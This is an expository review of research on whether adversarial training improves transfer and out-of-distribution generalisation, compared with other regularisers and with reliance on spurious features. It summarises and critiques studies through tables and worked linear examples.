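Yi and colleagues also prove that adversarial training reaches a robust model whose excess loss on shifted data falls roughly as 1/√n + 1/T after T training steps. The proof assumes that the lowest achievable adversarial loss is close to zero, that training cannot get stuck at a poor solution, and that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning it curves downwards in every direction. ReLU networks break the last assumption. Inside one linear region the logits change linearly with the input, and cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss can only curve upwards or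 stay straight.

Another theorem, on pretraining, bounds the loss on a downstream task by the pretrained model's loss under shift plus 2M times the total variation distance between the two datasets. Like the earlier bound based on this distance, it is uninformative when the datasets share no images.

The experiments tested shifts far outside those the theorem covers. Yi and colleagues trained ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions as ImageNet-C. The table shows accuracy (%) at the strongest corruption level.

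| Training | Unaltered | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Fog | Contrast | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.82 | 34.75 | 90.69 | 67.03 | 36.83 | 57.75 |
| ℓ2 budget of 0.17 | 94.93 | 70.39 | 89.37 | 51.08 | 19.49 | 71.00 |
| ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 | 93.48 | 80.18 | 88.15 | 41.00 | 16.10 | 73.78 |

Adversarial training at 2/255 gained 45 percentage points of accuracy on noise and lost 26 on fog. A guarantee that depends only on the size of a change cannot explain why the type of corruption matters so much. Yi and colleagues speculate that fog, brightness and contrast changes shrink the pixel values, which makes a fixed budget relatively larger. Smaller budgets did better on those corruptions. For every group of corruptions, accuracy rose and then fell as the budget grew. On ImageNet-C, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 raised accuracy from 15.0% to 36.3%. The ordinary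 network was probably a weak baseline, since brightness changes alone cut its accuracy from 74.0% to 33.7%.

Adversarial pretraining improved accuracy on CIFAR10-C much less than adversarial fine-tuning did. Networks pretrained adversarially on ImageNet and then fine-tuned ordinarily on CIFAR-10 averaged 70.6% and 70.7%, compared with 69.7% after ordinary pretraining. Ordinary pretraining followed by ℓ∞ adversarial fine-tuning gave 73.9%. In a text experiment, Yi and colleagues trained the language model BERT on short film reviews and tested it on long ones. Adding adversarial perturbations to its word representations during training raised test accuracy from 90.1% to 91.5%.

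### Linear models in which adversarial training helps transfer

In *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analyse a new task with a new head, which the equality does not cover. In their model, each source task has two classes, and an input is its label (+1 or −1) times a signal vector, plus noise. The signals of all tasks, including the target, lie in one low-dimensional subspace. Training fits a weight vector β of length at most 1 to each source task, and the main directions among these vectors become the features. The target task then needs only a small head on those features.

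Their loss is the negative of the label times the prediction, so the average loss on a task is −β·m, where m is the average of label times input over the training examples. An ℓ2 attacker adds ε‖β‖ to this loss. The best β points along m with length 1, as in ordinary training, if m is longer than ε, and is zero if m is shorter. With ε = 1, for example, the attacker doesn't change the best β for a task whose m has length 3, but makes it zero for a task whose m has length 0.6.

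Dropping the faint tasks helps because ordinary training gives every task a weight vector of length 1, however noisy its direction. Theorem 1 assumes that a fixed share of the source tasks have signals stronger by a factor of α, and that the budget lies between the faint and strong signals. Adversarial training then reduces the error bound for the features by a factor of α, even if the source classifiers become much worse.

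An ℓ∞ attacker adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, so training against it removes every input whose average signal is below ε. Theorem 2 shows that this helps when only about s of the p inputs carry signal and s² is much smaller than p. With p = 10,000 and s = 10, the main term in the error bound falls tenfold. But the bound also gains a factor of log(T + p), where T is the number of source tasks. That factor is above 9 here, so the improvement is clear only in larger problems.

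Without such structure, adversarial training can do little better than ordinary training. Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the feature error of any method, and ordinary training already comes close to it when the number of shared directions is small.

Xu and colleagues reply that the proof "implicitly depends on regularization" and covers only linear models. The formulas support the point about regularisation, since adding ε‖β‖ to the ordinary loss gives the same β without an attacker. But the gain depends on which tasks and inputs the penalty removes, and the lower limit also applies to regularised methods, so a penalty helps only if it fits the structure of the data.

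Deng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, and then fitted a new last layer on CIFAR-10. With 10% of ImageNet, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 73.0% to 82.8%. When a model trained on that 10% also labelled the remaining images, adversarial training raised accuracy from 78.8% to 87.8%. Adversarial training was already known to help on low-resolution targets, and these results show that it also helps when source labels are scarce. Deng and colleagues did not test the proposed mechanism, which would require checking whether the faint classes or features had dropped out, or trying an equivalent penalty.

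### Perturbations shaped like the expected shift

Uniform brightening is large in ℓ2 length but very simple, because it adds the same constant to every value of every image. An attacker restricted to simple changes shared across images could make much larger changes without destroying the images' content. Training against that attacker would cover a different set of shifts, those that add a common pattern to a whole domain.

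Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* that ordinary adversarial training helped little under larger shifts. With fixed settings on four image datasets, it raised average accuracy on unseen domains from 71.1% to 71.2%. On one of them, NICO, where objects appear in unfamiliar contexts, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 68.2%, and larger perturbation budgets hurt much more. Accuracy held up better as the budget grew when they used a single perturbation for each training domain.

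They then built two methods on the idea that backgrounds such as grass or snow repeat simple patterns. MAT learns several perturbations for each domain, usually 5 to 20, and adds one weighted mixture of them to every image in that domain. LDAT learns one perturbation per domain and restricts it to a low-rank matrix. This matrix is the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. The table shows accuracy (%) on unseen domains, with separately tuned settings.

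| Method | Average of four photo and artwork datasets | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.9 | 28.1 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 72.7 | 29.1 |
| LDAT | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| MAT | 73.9 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement is on Colored MNIST, a synthetic set of digits whose colour predicts the label in training but misleads in the test domain. Wang and colleagues chose the settings for this dataset using the test domain, which favours methods with more settings to tune. On the other four datasets the gain is at most one point.

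They also give a theorem for a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. Under ordinary training, a lower bound on the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature rises as the spurious correlation gets stronger. With domain-wide perturbations, and under a condition on the constants, the bound need not rise. A smaller lower bound allows less reliance on the spurious feature but does not prove that reliance falls.

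*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) connects the same idea to invariant risk minimisation, a 2019 method that looks for features on which one head is best in every training domain. For small budgets, ordinary adversarial training penalises the average size of the loss gradients of individual images, while training with one perturbation per domain penalises the size of the average gradient. If two images in a domain have gradients of 3 and −1, the first penalty is 2ε and the second is ε. The second is smaller because opposing sensitivities cancel, leaving only the sensitivity that the whole domain shares.

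The practical version of invariant risk minimisation penalises how much each domain's loss would change if all the model's outputs were slightly rescaled. Xin and colleagues prove that this penalty is the square of a reweighted version of the penalty for domain-wide perturbations. The two penalties match, up to a constant and the network's bias terms, only when each domain contains one image and the perturbation is a tiny multiple of that image.

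Their method raised accuracy on Colored MNIST, averaged over three test domains, from 58.5% to 68.4%, while invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2%. The gains on three datasets of natural images and artwork were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 points. Of the two larger gains, the one on NICO is no bigger than the margins of error, and the other depends on very few runs. The best ℓ2 budgets on NICO were between 0.01 and 0.1. Even on a 32×32 image, a perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly, changes each value by less than half a step out of 255. Xin and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that the perturbations hide the background, but these are too small to do that. Budgets above 1 lowered accuracy to between 65% and 68%, so this method did not cover shifts as large as the brightness change either.

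### Robustness on unseen tasks

Robust pretraining can also pass on robustness itself. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies transformers without the usual softmax step in their attention layers. The model adapts to a new task by in-context learning, using N labelled examples supplied with the input to classify, and its weights never change. Pretraining covers T tasks, and the adversarial attacks change only the input to classify, not the examples.

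Each task has two classes of Gaussian data. All tasks share one mean and one covariance, but each is rotated randomly, so a new task looks different from every earlier one. Kumano proves that, on every such task, the adversarially pretrained model approaches the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T + 1/N if the transformer has enough layers and the attacker cannot cancel the mean entirely. For an ordinarily pretrained model, a fixed gap remains even with unlimited tasks and examples, except in simple cases such as equal noise in every direction.

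The optimal robust classifier is regularised. Its weights, before the rotation, are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance, and τ is the strength of an ℓ2 penalty and grows with the attack budget. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. With no attack, the best weights are 1 and 20, and the error is 1.3%. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 raises that classifier's error to 67%. The best weights against this attacker are about 0.77 and 0.65, which reduce the error under attack to 22% but raise the error on unaltered inputs to 12%.

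More data cannot remove this loss, because both classifiers in the example already use the exact means and variances. Kumano proves that the loss of clean accuracy can persist even with unlimited tasks and examples. Within each task, ordinary prediction needs one example to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs a number that grows as the square root of the input dimension.

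Adversarial pretraining produced the same trade-off in six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention, tested on real images from classes absent from pretraining. On two-class tasks from Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

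The theory keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas the ImageNet models that lost robustness in Yamada and Otani's experiments were fully fine-tuned. The theory also depends on how similar the tasks are. A rotation leaves ℓ2 lengths unchanged, so the same perturbation budget is equally hard to withstand in every task. Kumano leaves open whether the result holds when the means and covariances differ between tasks.

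## Controlled experiments that vary one regulariser at a time

If regularisation explains why adversarially trained networks transfer well, other regularisers should improve transfer too, even when they leave a network easy to attack. Xu and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the training procedure at a time and measuring both transfer and robustness. As regularisation got stronger, target accuracy usually rose relative to source accuracy, and robustness often fell.

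### Two domain pairs and a relative score

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and transferred it to SVHN, and trained another on ImageNet and transferred it to CIFAR-10. They used fixed-feature transfer, training only a new last layer for 40 passes through the target data. They chose CIFAR-10 as the target for ImageNet because it showed the strongest positive link with robustness in the study by Salman and colleagues.

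The experiments measured robustness on the source domain with a mild 20-step PGD attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. They measured transfer with the relative score, which compares a network's target accuracy minus its source accuracy with the same difference for an ordinary network.

### Penalties on the last layer and on the extractor

The first experiments changed the size of the last layer's weights during source training, either by adding a penalty on them to the loss or by fixing their size directly. Xu and colleagues reasoned that larger last-layer weights let a network produce the same outputs from smaller features, and that increasing these weights therefore indirectly regularises the feature extractor.

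As the last layer grew, the relative score rose and robustness fell, with a correlation of about −0.9. Their explanation is that smaller features transfer better, as their theory predicts, while the network as a whole has a larger norm and is easier to attack. The correlation is weak evidence of a direct link, because any two quantities that change steadily with a setting will correlate strongly when only that setting is varied.

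The next experiments penalised the extractor itself, with either weight decay or the Jacobian penalty. Stronger penalties again raised the relative score but significantly reduced robustness. The drop is surprising for the Jacobian penalty, which Hoffman and colleagues had proposed as a way to make networks robust. Xu and colleagues attribute it to lower accuracy on the source domain. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under attack, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

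### Noise, blur and rotation

Two augmentations, Gaussian noise and posterising, degraded the pixel values. Posterising keeps only the first few of each value's eight bits, so keeping three bits leaves 8 possible levels instead of 256. The relative score rose with the strength of both augmentations. Robustness improved with a small amount of either and fell with a large amount.

Two more augmentations, used only for transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, removed fine detail. Rescaling shrinks an image by a factor m and enlarges it again, and blurring averages neighbouring pixels. Both raised the relative score and lowered robustness. Xu and colleagues say they tried them because CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than ImageNet images, so they expected training on images without fine detail to help. This reason has little to do with their theorem.

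That makes it hard to count these two results as evidence for regularisation in general. The resolution test by Salman and colleagues had already shown how much the small size of CIFAR-10 images matters. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) found that networks trained on larger images usually generalise better to other datasets. It compared training at 32×32 pixels with training at 64×64, 128×128 and 224×224, using 48 matched pairs of experiments for each larger size. Removing detail therefore probably helps when the target also lacks that detail, and hurts otherwise.

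Rotation and translation had no clear effect on the relative score. Xu and colleagues take this as support for their theory, because neither meets their conditions for an augmentation to act as a regulariser. But several augmentations that raised the score also break those conditions:

- Posterising by cutting off the last bits rounds every value down. Keeping four bits lowers values by about 7.5 steps out of 255 on average, so the average change is not zero.
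- Blurring and rescaling smooth every image, so the average transformation is not the identity.

In their talk on the paper, however, they list blur and rescaling as regularisers, so the conditions don't separate the augmentations that helped from those that didn't. For transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, a simpler explanation is that noise, posterising, blur and rescaling all make fine detail less useful, while rotation and translation mostly preserve it.

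### The counterexamples

Xu and colleagues describe several of these results as counterexamples to the idea that robustness and transfer go together. The clearest are rescaling, blur, the large last layer and the two penalties on the extractor, because in each case the relative score rose as robustness fell. Strong noise and posterising had the same effect.

The counterexamples show that a network can improve its relative score without becoming more robust. They do not refute Salman and colleagues' hypothesis that robustness helps when source accuracy stays fixed, because source accuracy changed in these sweeps and none of the regularised networks was adversarially trained.

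Xu and colleagues repeated the experiments with two other architectures, a small network with four convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 to SVHN and a WideResNet-50 for ImageNet to CIFAR-10. They left out settings in which training failed to converge, and the Jacobian penalty needed too much memory for the WideResNet-50.

They also replaced PGD with three of the attacks in AutoAttack, run for 100 steps, and the trends were similar. They lowered the budget to 0.2 because the stronger attack reduced accuracy, which made the trend harder to see. These checks make it unlikely that the results depend on a weak attack, but they used the same domain pairs and relative score.

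### How lost source accuracy raises the score

A network can improve its relative score just by getting worse on the source, so even one that guesses at random can beat an ordinary network on this measure. The ordinary ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues scored 75.8% on ImageNet and 79.6% on CIFAR-10 with frozen features, while random guessing scores 0.1% and 10%. The guessing network's relative score is (10 − 0.1) − (79.6 − 75.8) = 6.1, which would count as a clear improvement in transfer.

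The relative score can also create a negative relationship between transfer and robustness. Suppose strong weight decay lowers source accuracy from 95% to 85% and leaves target accuracy unchanged. The relative score rises by 10 points. Robust accuracy is now at most 85% and will probably fall along with clean accuracy. A plot of the relative score against robust accuracy would show transfer improving as robustness declines, although the network is no better on the target.

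### Absolute accuracy on the target

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their appendix by plotting target accuracy alone. Most of the regularisers and augmentations could beat ordinary training on this measure, and some also beat adversarial training. A strong Jacobian penalty lowered target accuracy, which they attribute to the loss of clean accuracy on the source.

These plots are the best evidence in the paper that other regularisers can replace adversarial training. But the comparison favours the regularisers, because it includes several strengths of each one and shows adversarial training only as a single reference line. The study by Salman and colleagues had the opposite bias, because it used nine attack budgets and only one strength of weight decay. Picking the best strength after seeing the target accuracy also makes a regulariser look somewhat better than it would on a new dataset.

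### Tuning weight decay for the target

A later study, *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (Hedges, 2025), supports the claim about weight decay in terms of absolute accuracy. Hedges trained small networks with eight strengths of weight decay from 0 to 0.01 and averaged the results over five random seeds. The sources and targets were different classes from the same dataset, such as a group of animals and a group of mostly vehicles in CIFAR-10, and the networks received only 5% or 10% of the target training data.

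In all three experiments, the best weight decay for transfer was stronger than the best for the source. It was about 0.01 instead of 0.00001 on MNIST, 0.01 instead of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, and 0.001 instead of 0.00001 on 20 Newsgroups, a text dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best value for transfer was the strongest tested, so the true optimum may be stronger. Hedges did not measure robustness or include adversarial training.

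The accompanying theory covers linear regression in which training on the target starts from the source weights and penalises moving away from them. Suppose the correct source weights are (2, 0) and the correct target weights are (1, 1). The best multiple of the source weights to start from is (1, 0), so a stronger penalty during source training helps by shrinking them. If the correct target weights are (3, 1), the best starting point is (3, 0), so a weaker penalty is better.

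Hedges proves that this reversal happens when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The best multiple, ρ, determines which way the penalty should change. In simulations, the best source penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the best one for the source at ρ = 0.8, and about 0.7 times at ρ = 1.2. Each ρ has a single best penalty, so regularising beyond it makes transfer worse. Xu and colleagues' bound can only fall as regularisation gets stronger, so it cannot locate this point.

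### Regularisers that make transfer worse

Some common regularisers reduce transfer at any useful strength. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine objectives, then fitted a new last layer on eight target datasets. The table shows accuracy (%) for ordinary training and four of the regularisers. Label smoothing mixes each correct answer with all the others. Dropout sets random features to zero during training, and the logit penalty discourages large outputs.

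| Training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Cars | Class separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0 | 92.4 | 60.3 | 0.349 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 91.6 | 54.8 | 0.420 |
| Dropout on the features | 77.5 | 91.4 | 54.7 | 0.461 |
| Stronger L2 penalty on the last layer | 77.7 | 91.0 | 50.3 | 0.572 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 90.2 | 48.3 | 0.601 |

All four regularisers improved ImageNet accuracy and lowered accuracy on seven of the eight targets. The exception was Pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. *MaxSup* (2025) found the same for label smoothing, which lowered accuracy on all six targets tested, for example from 70.2% to 64.5% on a dataset of bird species.

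Class separation, shown in the last column of the table, may explain this. It is high when the features of images from one class lie close together compared with the features of all images. Kornblith and colleagues argue that bunching a class together discards differences within it that a new task may need. They tested this by varying a setting called the temperature in another training objective. Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6% while class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770. Accuracy on Cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%, and ImageNet accuracy was too stable to explain that fall.

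This is another possible explanation for Xu and colleagues' last-layer result. A strong penalty on the last layer hurt transfer in both studies, but Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to larger features. A new head can undo a change of scale, but it can't recover differences that the features have lost.

Dropout is the hardest case for the regularisation account. It multiplies each feature by a random factor that averages 1, so it meets the conditions that Xu and colleagues set for augmenting features. Yet it lowered transfer both in absolute terms and on their relative score. This does not contradict their theorem, because the theorem only bounds the loss and their analysis of augmentation assumes squared loss. But it does show that meeting the conditions does not guarantee better transfer in practice.

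The differences almost vanished when Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network. Average accuracy was then 86.2% for ordinary training and between 86.2% and 86.4% for the four regularisers. The regularisers mainly affected the last few layers, which change a lot during retraining.

### Adversarial training and its alternatives on 19 targets

The broadest recent comparison is by Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*. They trained ResNet-34s on ImageNet in several ways, including adversarial training, Gaussian noise, and a mixture of ordinary and stylised images. They then froze the features and fitted a new last layer on 19 datasets.

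Three other networks were trained partly to match the predictions of a second network, called a teacher. One teacher received recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness. The others received edge maps or simulated event recordings.

The robustness score in the table summarises accuracy under PGD attacks of up to 1/255 in ℓ∞ (higher is better). The last column gives the relative score, computed from average target accuracy.

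| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Robustness score | Average change on targets (points) | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 24.1 | −1.8 | +6.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 11.5 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Stylised images added | 72.2 | 6.5 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7 | 8.9 | +1.6 | +5.8 |
| Edge-map teacher | 71.1 | 7.5 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
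| Simulated-event teacher | 71.8 | 10.2 | −5.4 | −3.3 |

Adversarial training has the highest relative score, yet it lowered average target accuracy by 1.8 points. Its score is positive only because it lost 7.9 points on ImageNet. Robustness does not predict the average change in target accuracy either, since the network with the event-camera teacher gained the most but was only slightly more robust than the ordinary one.

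The effect of adversarial training depended heavily on the target dataset. It helped on six of the 19 datasets and hurt on 12. It gained 14.6 points on CIFAR-100, 10.8 on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 on MNIST, all of which have images of 32×32 pixels or smaller. It lost between 8.7 and 9.5 points on Cars, Textures, Flowers and Food. A study that used only CIFAR-10 as its target, as Xu and colleagues did for ImageNet, would have found a large benefit.

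The training recipes differ in ways that weaken the comparison. The adversarial and noise networks used label smoothing and much weaker weight decay than the ordinary network, which used plain labels. Label smoothing reduced transfer in the experiments of Kornblith and colleagues, so it could account for the small drop in transfer with Gaussian noise. Adversarial training also ran for 50 passes through the data instead of 120, with fewer augmentations.

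The attack budget probably matters more. Kihara and colleagues used only one, 8/255 in ℓ∞, which is large for ImageNet. Salman and colleagues found the best budget for most high-resolution targets was about a tenth of the best for CIFAR-10. Training against a weaker attack would probably have hurt transfer less on Cars and Food and helped it less on CIFAR.

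## Tests in which a misleading feature stops predicting the label

Most of the transfer experiments so far give the network new classes and a new last layer. In another kind of shift, the classes stay the same but a feature that predicted the label in training no longer does. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argued that adversarial training can increase reliance on such spurious features, even though it discourages reliance on fragile cues. Their mechanism also matters for the regularisation account, because an ordinary penalty on the weights can have the same effect.

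### How spreading the weight weakens an attacker

If a model uses only core features, an attacker can direct the whole budget at them. Spurious features predict the label less well, but the attacker has no reason to alter them while the model ignores them, so the model can lower its loss under attack by moving some weight onto the spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game. At equilibrium, the model uses both kinds of feature and relies more on the spurious ones as the budget grows.

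Suppose the correct answer y equals a core feature x1, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and in the training data a spurious feature x2 is an exact copy of x1. Linear models with weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) both predict y perfectly on this data.

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift the first model's prediction by ε by changing x1 alone. The best attack on the second model changes each feature by 0.71ε and shifts the prediction by only 0.71ε. The table gives the largest shift as a multiple of ε.

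| Weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Both models fit the training data exactly, so their only error comes from the shift. Adversarial training with ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks favours the model with weights (½, ½). Under ℓ∞ attacks the two models have the same adversarial loss, because the attacker can change both features by ε at once and splitting the weight gives no protection.

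The tie depends on the features' scale. If x2 is three times x1, the weights (0, ⅓) also fit perfectly, and an ℓ∞ attacker shifts the prediction by only ε/3, so adversarial training puts all the weight on x2, the spurious feature. If x2 is half of x1, a model that uses x2 alone needs a weight of 2, which lets the attacker shift the prediction by 2ε, so adversarial training gives x2 no weight.

Now suppose x2 becomes independent of x1 in the target domain and has variance 1. The model with weights (1, 0) still makes no errors. The error of the (½, ½) model is (x1 − x2)/2, which has variance ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, half that of always predicting zero. In the ℓ∞ example, if x2 keeps its larger scale but becomes independent of x1, the model with weights (0, ⅓) has an error variance of 2, twice that of always predicting zero.

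Retraining the last layer repairs this only if the extractor represents the two features separately. If it outputs only ½x1 + ½x2, the lowest possible error variance is still 0.5, as in the linear model of Tahir and colleagues at an angle of 45°.

### The loss under attack for Gaussian data

Moayeri and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σ, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of the core features plus Gaussian noise of variance v. Write θ₀ for the correct weights, which are zero on every spurious feature. A model with weights θ has an average squared error on unaltered data of

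σ² = (θ − θ₀)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ₀) + v

Their Theorem 1 states that its average loss under attack is

L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖\*)²

where c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, c₂ = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, and ‖θ‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. The proof starts from the loss on one example, (|r| + ε‖θ‖\*)², and averages it over the data. The only awkward part is the average of |r|, the size of the residual. For Gaussian data the residual is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so that average is exactly c₁σ.

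The weights that minimise L can differ from the correct ones and be non-zero on spurious features. To see how often that happens, Moayeri and colleagues minimised L numerically for two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance on spurious features as those features' share of the squared weights.

With ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, this share rose with the attack budget. For ℓ1, it levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, which is 60% when six of ten features are spurious and four are core. With ℓ∞ attacks, the model ignored the spurious features until the researchers increased the scale of those features.

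They then broke the correlations by adding random noise to the relation between the features. This always degraded a model that could use all the features more than one restricted to the core features, even where the first model had the lower loss before the shift.

They state two limits. The theorem assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which fits a background better than the colour of an object. It also describes the average loss over the whole distribution, not the result of training on a finite sample.

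### Weight decay makes the same choice

The same harm arises without an attacker. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for (1, 0) and ½ for (½, ½), so it also favours splitting the weight. Ordinary gradient descent starting from zero weights ends at (½, ½) as well, because the two inputs are identical and their weights receive identical updates.

The methods give different results when x2 is a noisy copy of x1. Suppose both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Ordinary training with unlimited data now finds the weights (1, 0), because x2 adds nothing once x1 is known. Weight decay of strength 0.1 gives (0.725, 0.225), and that model's average squared error rises from 0.015 in training to 0.126 once x2 becomes independent of x1.

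Training against an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of about 0.55 gives the same weights as this weight decay. At that budget, the formula for L gives 0.30 for weights (1, 0) and 0.27 for weights (0.725, 0.225).

The match arises because L depends on the weights only through the ordinary error σ and the size ‖θ‖\*, and rises with both. The weights that minimise L therefore have the lowest ordinary error possible for their size. When size means ℓ2 length, the weights with that property are the solutions of ridge regression at its various strengths. So for this kind of data, some strength of weight decay would produce the same reliance on spurious features as ℓ2 adversarial training.

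Under ℓ∞ attacks, the matching penalty is the Lasso's, the sum of the absolute weights. When the two features have the same scale, this penalty gives the noisy copy, x2, no weight at any strength. When the scale of x2 is more than about 1.11 times that of x1 (one divided by the correlation), a strong enough attack shifts weight onto x2.

This complicates Xu and colleagues' argument. If adversarial training helps transfer because it regularises, it can hurt transfer for the same reason when a correlation in the training data no longer holds in the target domain. Consistent with this, Sagawa and colleagues found that a much stronger weight penalty greatly lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under ordinary training.

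### Twenty robust networks on changed backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on networks released by Salman and colleagues, which are related to the networks that transferred well to CIFAR. The main set contains ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, with each architecture trained on ImageNet at five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

They began with two collections of shifted photographs, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. The corruptions in ImageNet-C damage both the object and the background, so the background still predicts the label. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

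The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was roughly the same for all the networks, but the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for the robust networks. The researchers conclude that adversarial training hurts only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

Dividing ObjectNet accuracy by ImageNet accuracy is a poor correction for lost accuracy, though. Miller and colleagues found straight lines on probit-scaled axes, where equal distances do not correspond to equal ratios. Suppose an ordinary network scores 76% on ImageNet and 36% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.47. A weaker ordinary network that scores 56% on ImageNet, with the same gap on those axes, would score about 18% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.32. The ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 also scores 56% on ImageNet, so lost accuracy alone could account for much of a drop in its ratio. ObjectNet also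 rotates the objects, so it does not isolate the effect of the background.

The tests that change only the background are more direct. ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background. The background comes from another image of the same class in one version and from an image of a random class in the other. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. On Waterbirds, the researchers froze each network's features, trained a new last layer on the standard training set, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

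They also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared how much each reduced performance, using the ten-class dataset RIVAL10 and the full 1,000-class Salient ImageNet-1M.

| Test | ℓ2-trained networks | ℓ∞-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 background gap | Larger than ordinary in 9 of 10 | Larger in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds gap | Larger in 10 of 10 | Larger in 6 of 10 |
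| Noise on RIVAL10 | Less sensitive to the object as the budget grows | Less sensitive to the object |
| Noise on Salient ImageNet-1M | Less sensitive to core regions as the budget grows | No such fall |

On ImageNet-9, the background gap was 18.9% of accuracy on same-class backgrounds for the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, and 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

The evidence for ℓ2 training is fairly strong. The ten networks share only two ordinary baselines, so one odd baseline could skew several comparisons at once. But it could not explain why the gaps grew almost steadily with the budget. The pattern also held in a wider ResNet-50 and in five other architectures. In the wider network, the ImageNet-9 gap at an ℓ2 budget of 5 was 50% larger than the ordinary network's.

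For ℓ∞ training, five out of ten and six out of ten are about what chance would give. The researchers say their theory does not explain why some ℓ∞-trained versions of the wider network relied less on backgrounds than the ordinary version did.

They suggest that the two noise tests disagree because the background features differ in scale. The ten classes have very different backgrounds, and an ℓ∞ attacker cannot erase such large differences. With 1,000 classes, the differences are much smaller. This agrees with the linear model, but they did not measure the scale of the background features in either dataset.

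Another possible explanation for the Waterbirds result is that adversarial training removed fine detail from the birds, making the background the easier cue. The new last layer learns from data in which 95% of the backgrounds match the bird, so it will use the background if that is easier. Training the last layer on balanced data would show whether the robust features still contain the information needed to tell the birds apart.

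### A spurious feature that protects against attacks

If spurious features help a robust model, adding one should make a network harder to attack as long as the feature keeps predicting the label. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by tinting the images. They raised the red values by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in most images from five classes, and the green values in most images from the other five. In the strongest version, 19 out of 20 images had the tint assigned to their class.

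They trained ResNet-18s on these images in the ordinary way, then attacked them on test images tinted by the same rule. The stronger the colour cue in training, the higher the accuracy under attack. The cue also raised clean accuracy, but it raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much. Making images brighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect.

The tint survives because it is large. A shift of 0.25 is about eight times the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Its ℓ2 length, before any pixel clipping, is 0.25 × √1,024 = 8, which is 16 times the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The attacker can't undo it and has to attack the object instead. Robustness to small perturbations therefore favours large features, whether or not they relate to the object.

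The researchers saw the same with backgrounds. They fine-tuned robust and ordinary networks on each of the two ImageNet-9 versions and attacked them on test images from the same version. In nearly all cases, backgrounds that predicted the class improved accuracy under attack more than they improved clean accuracy.

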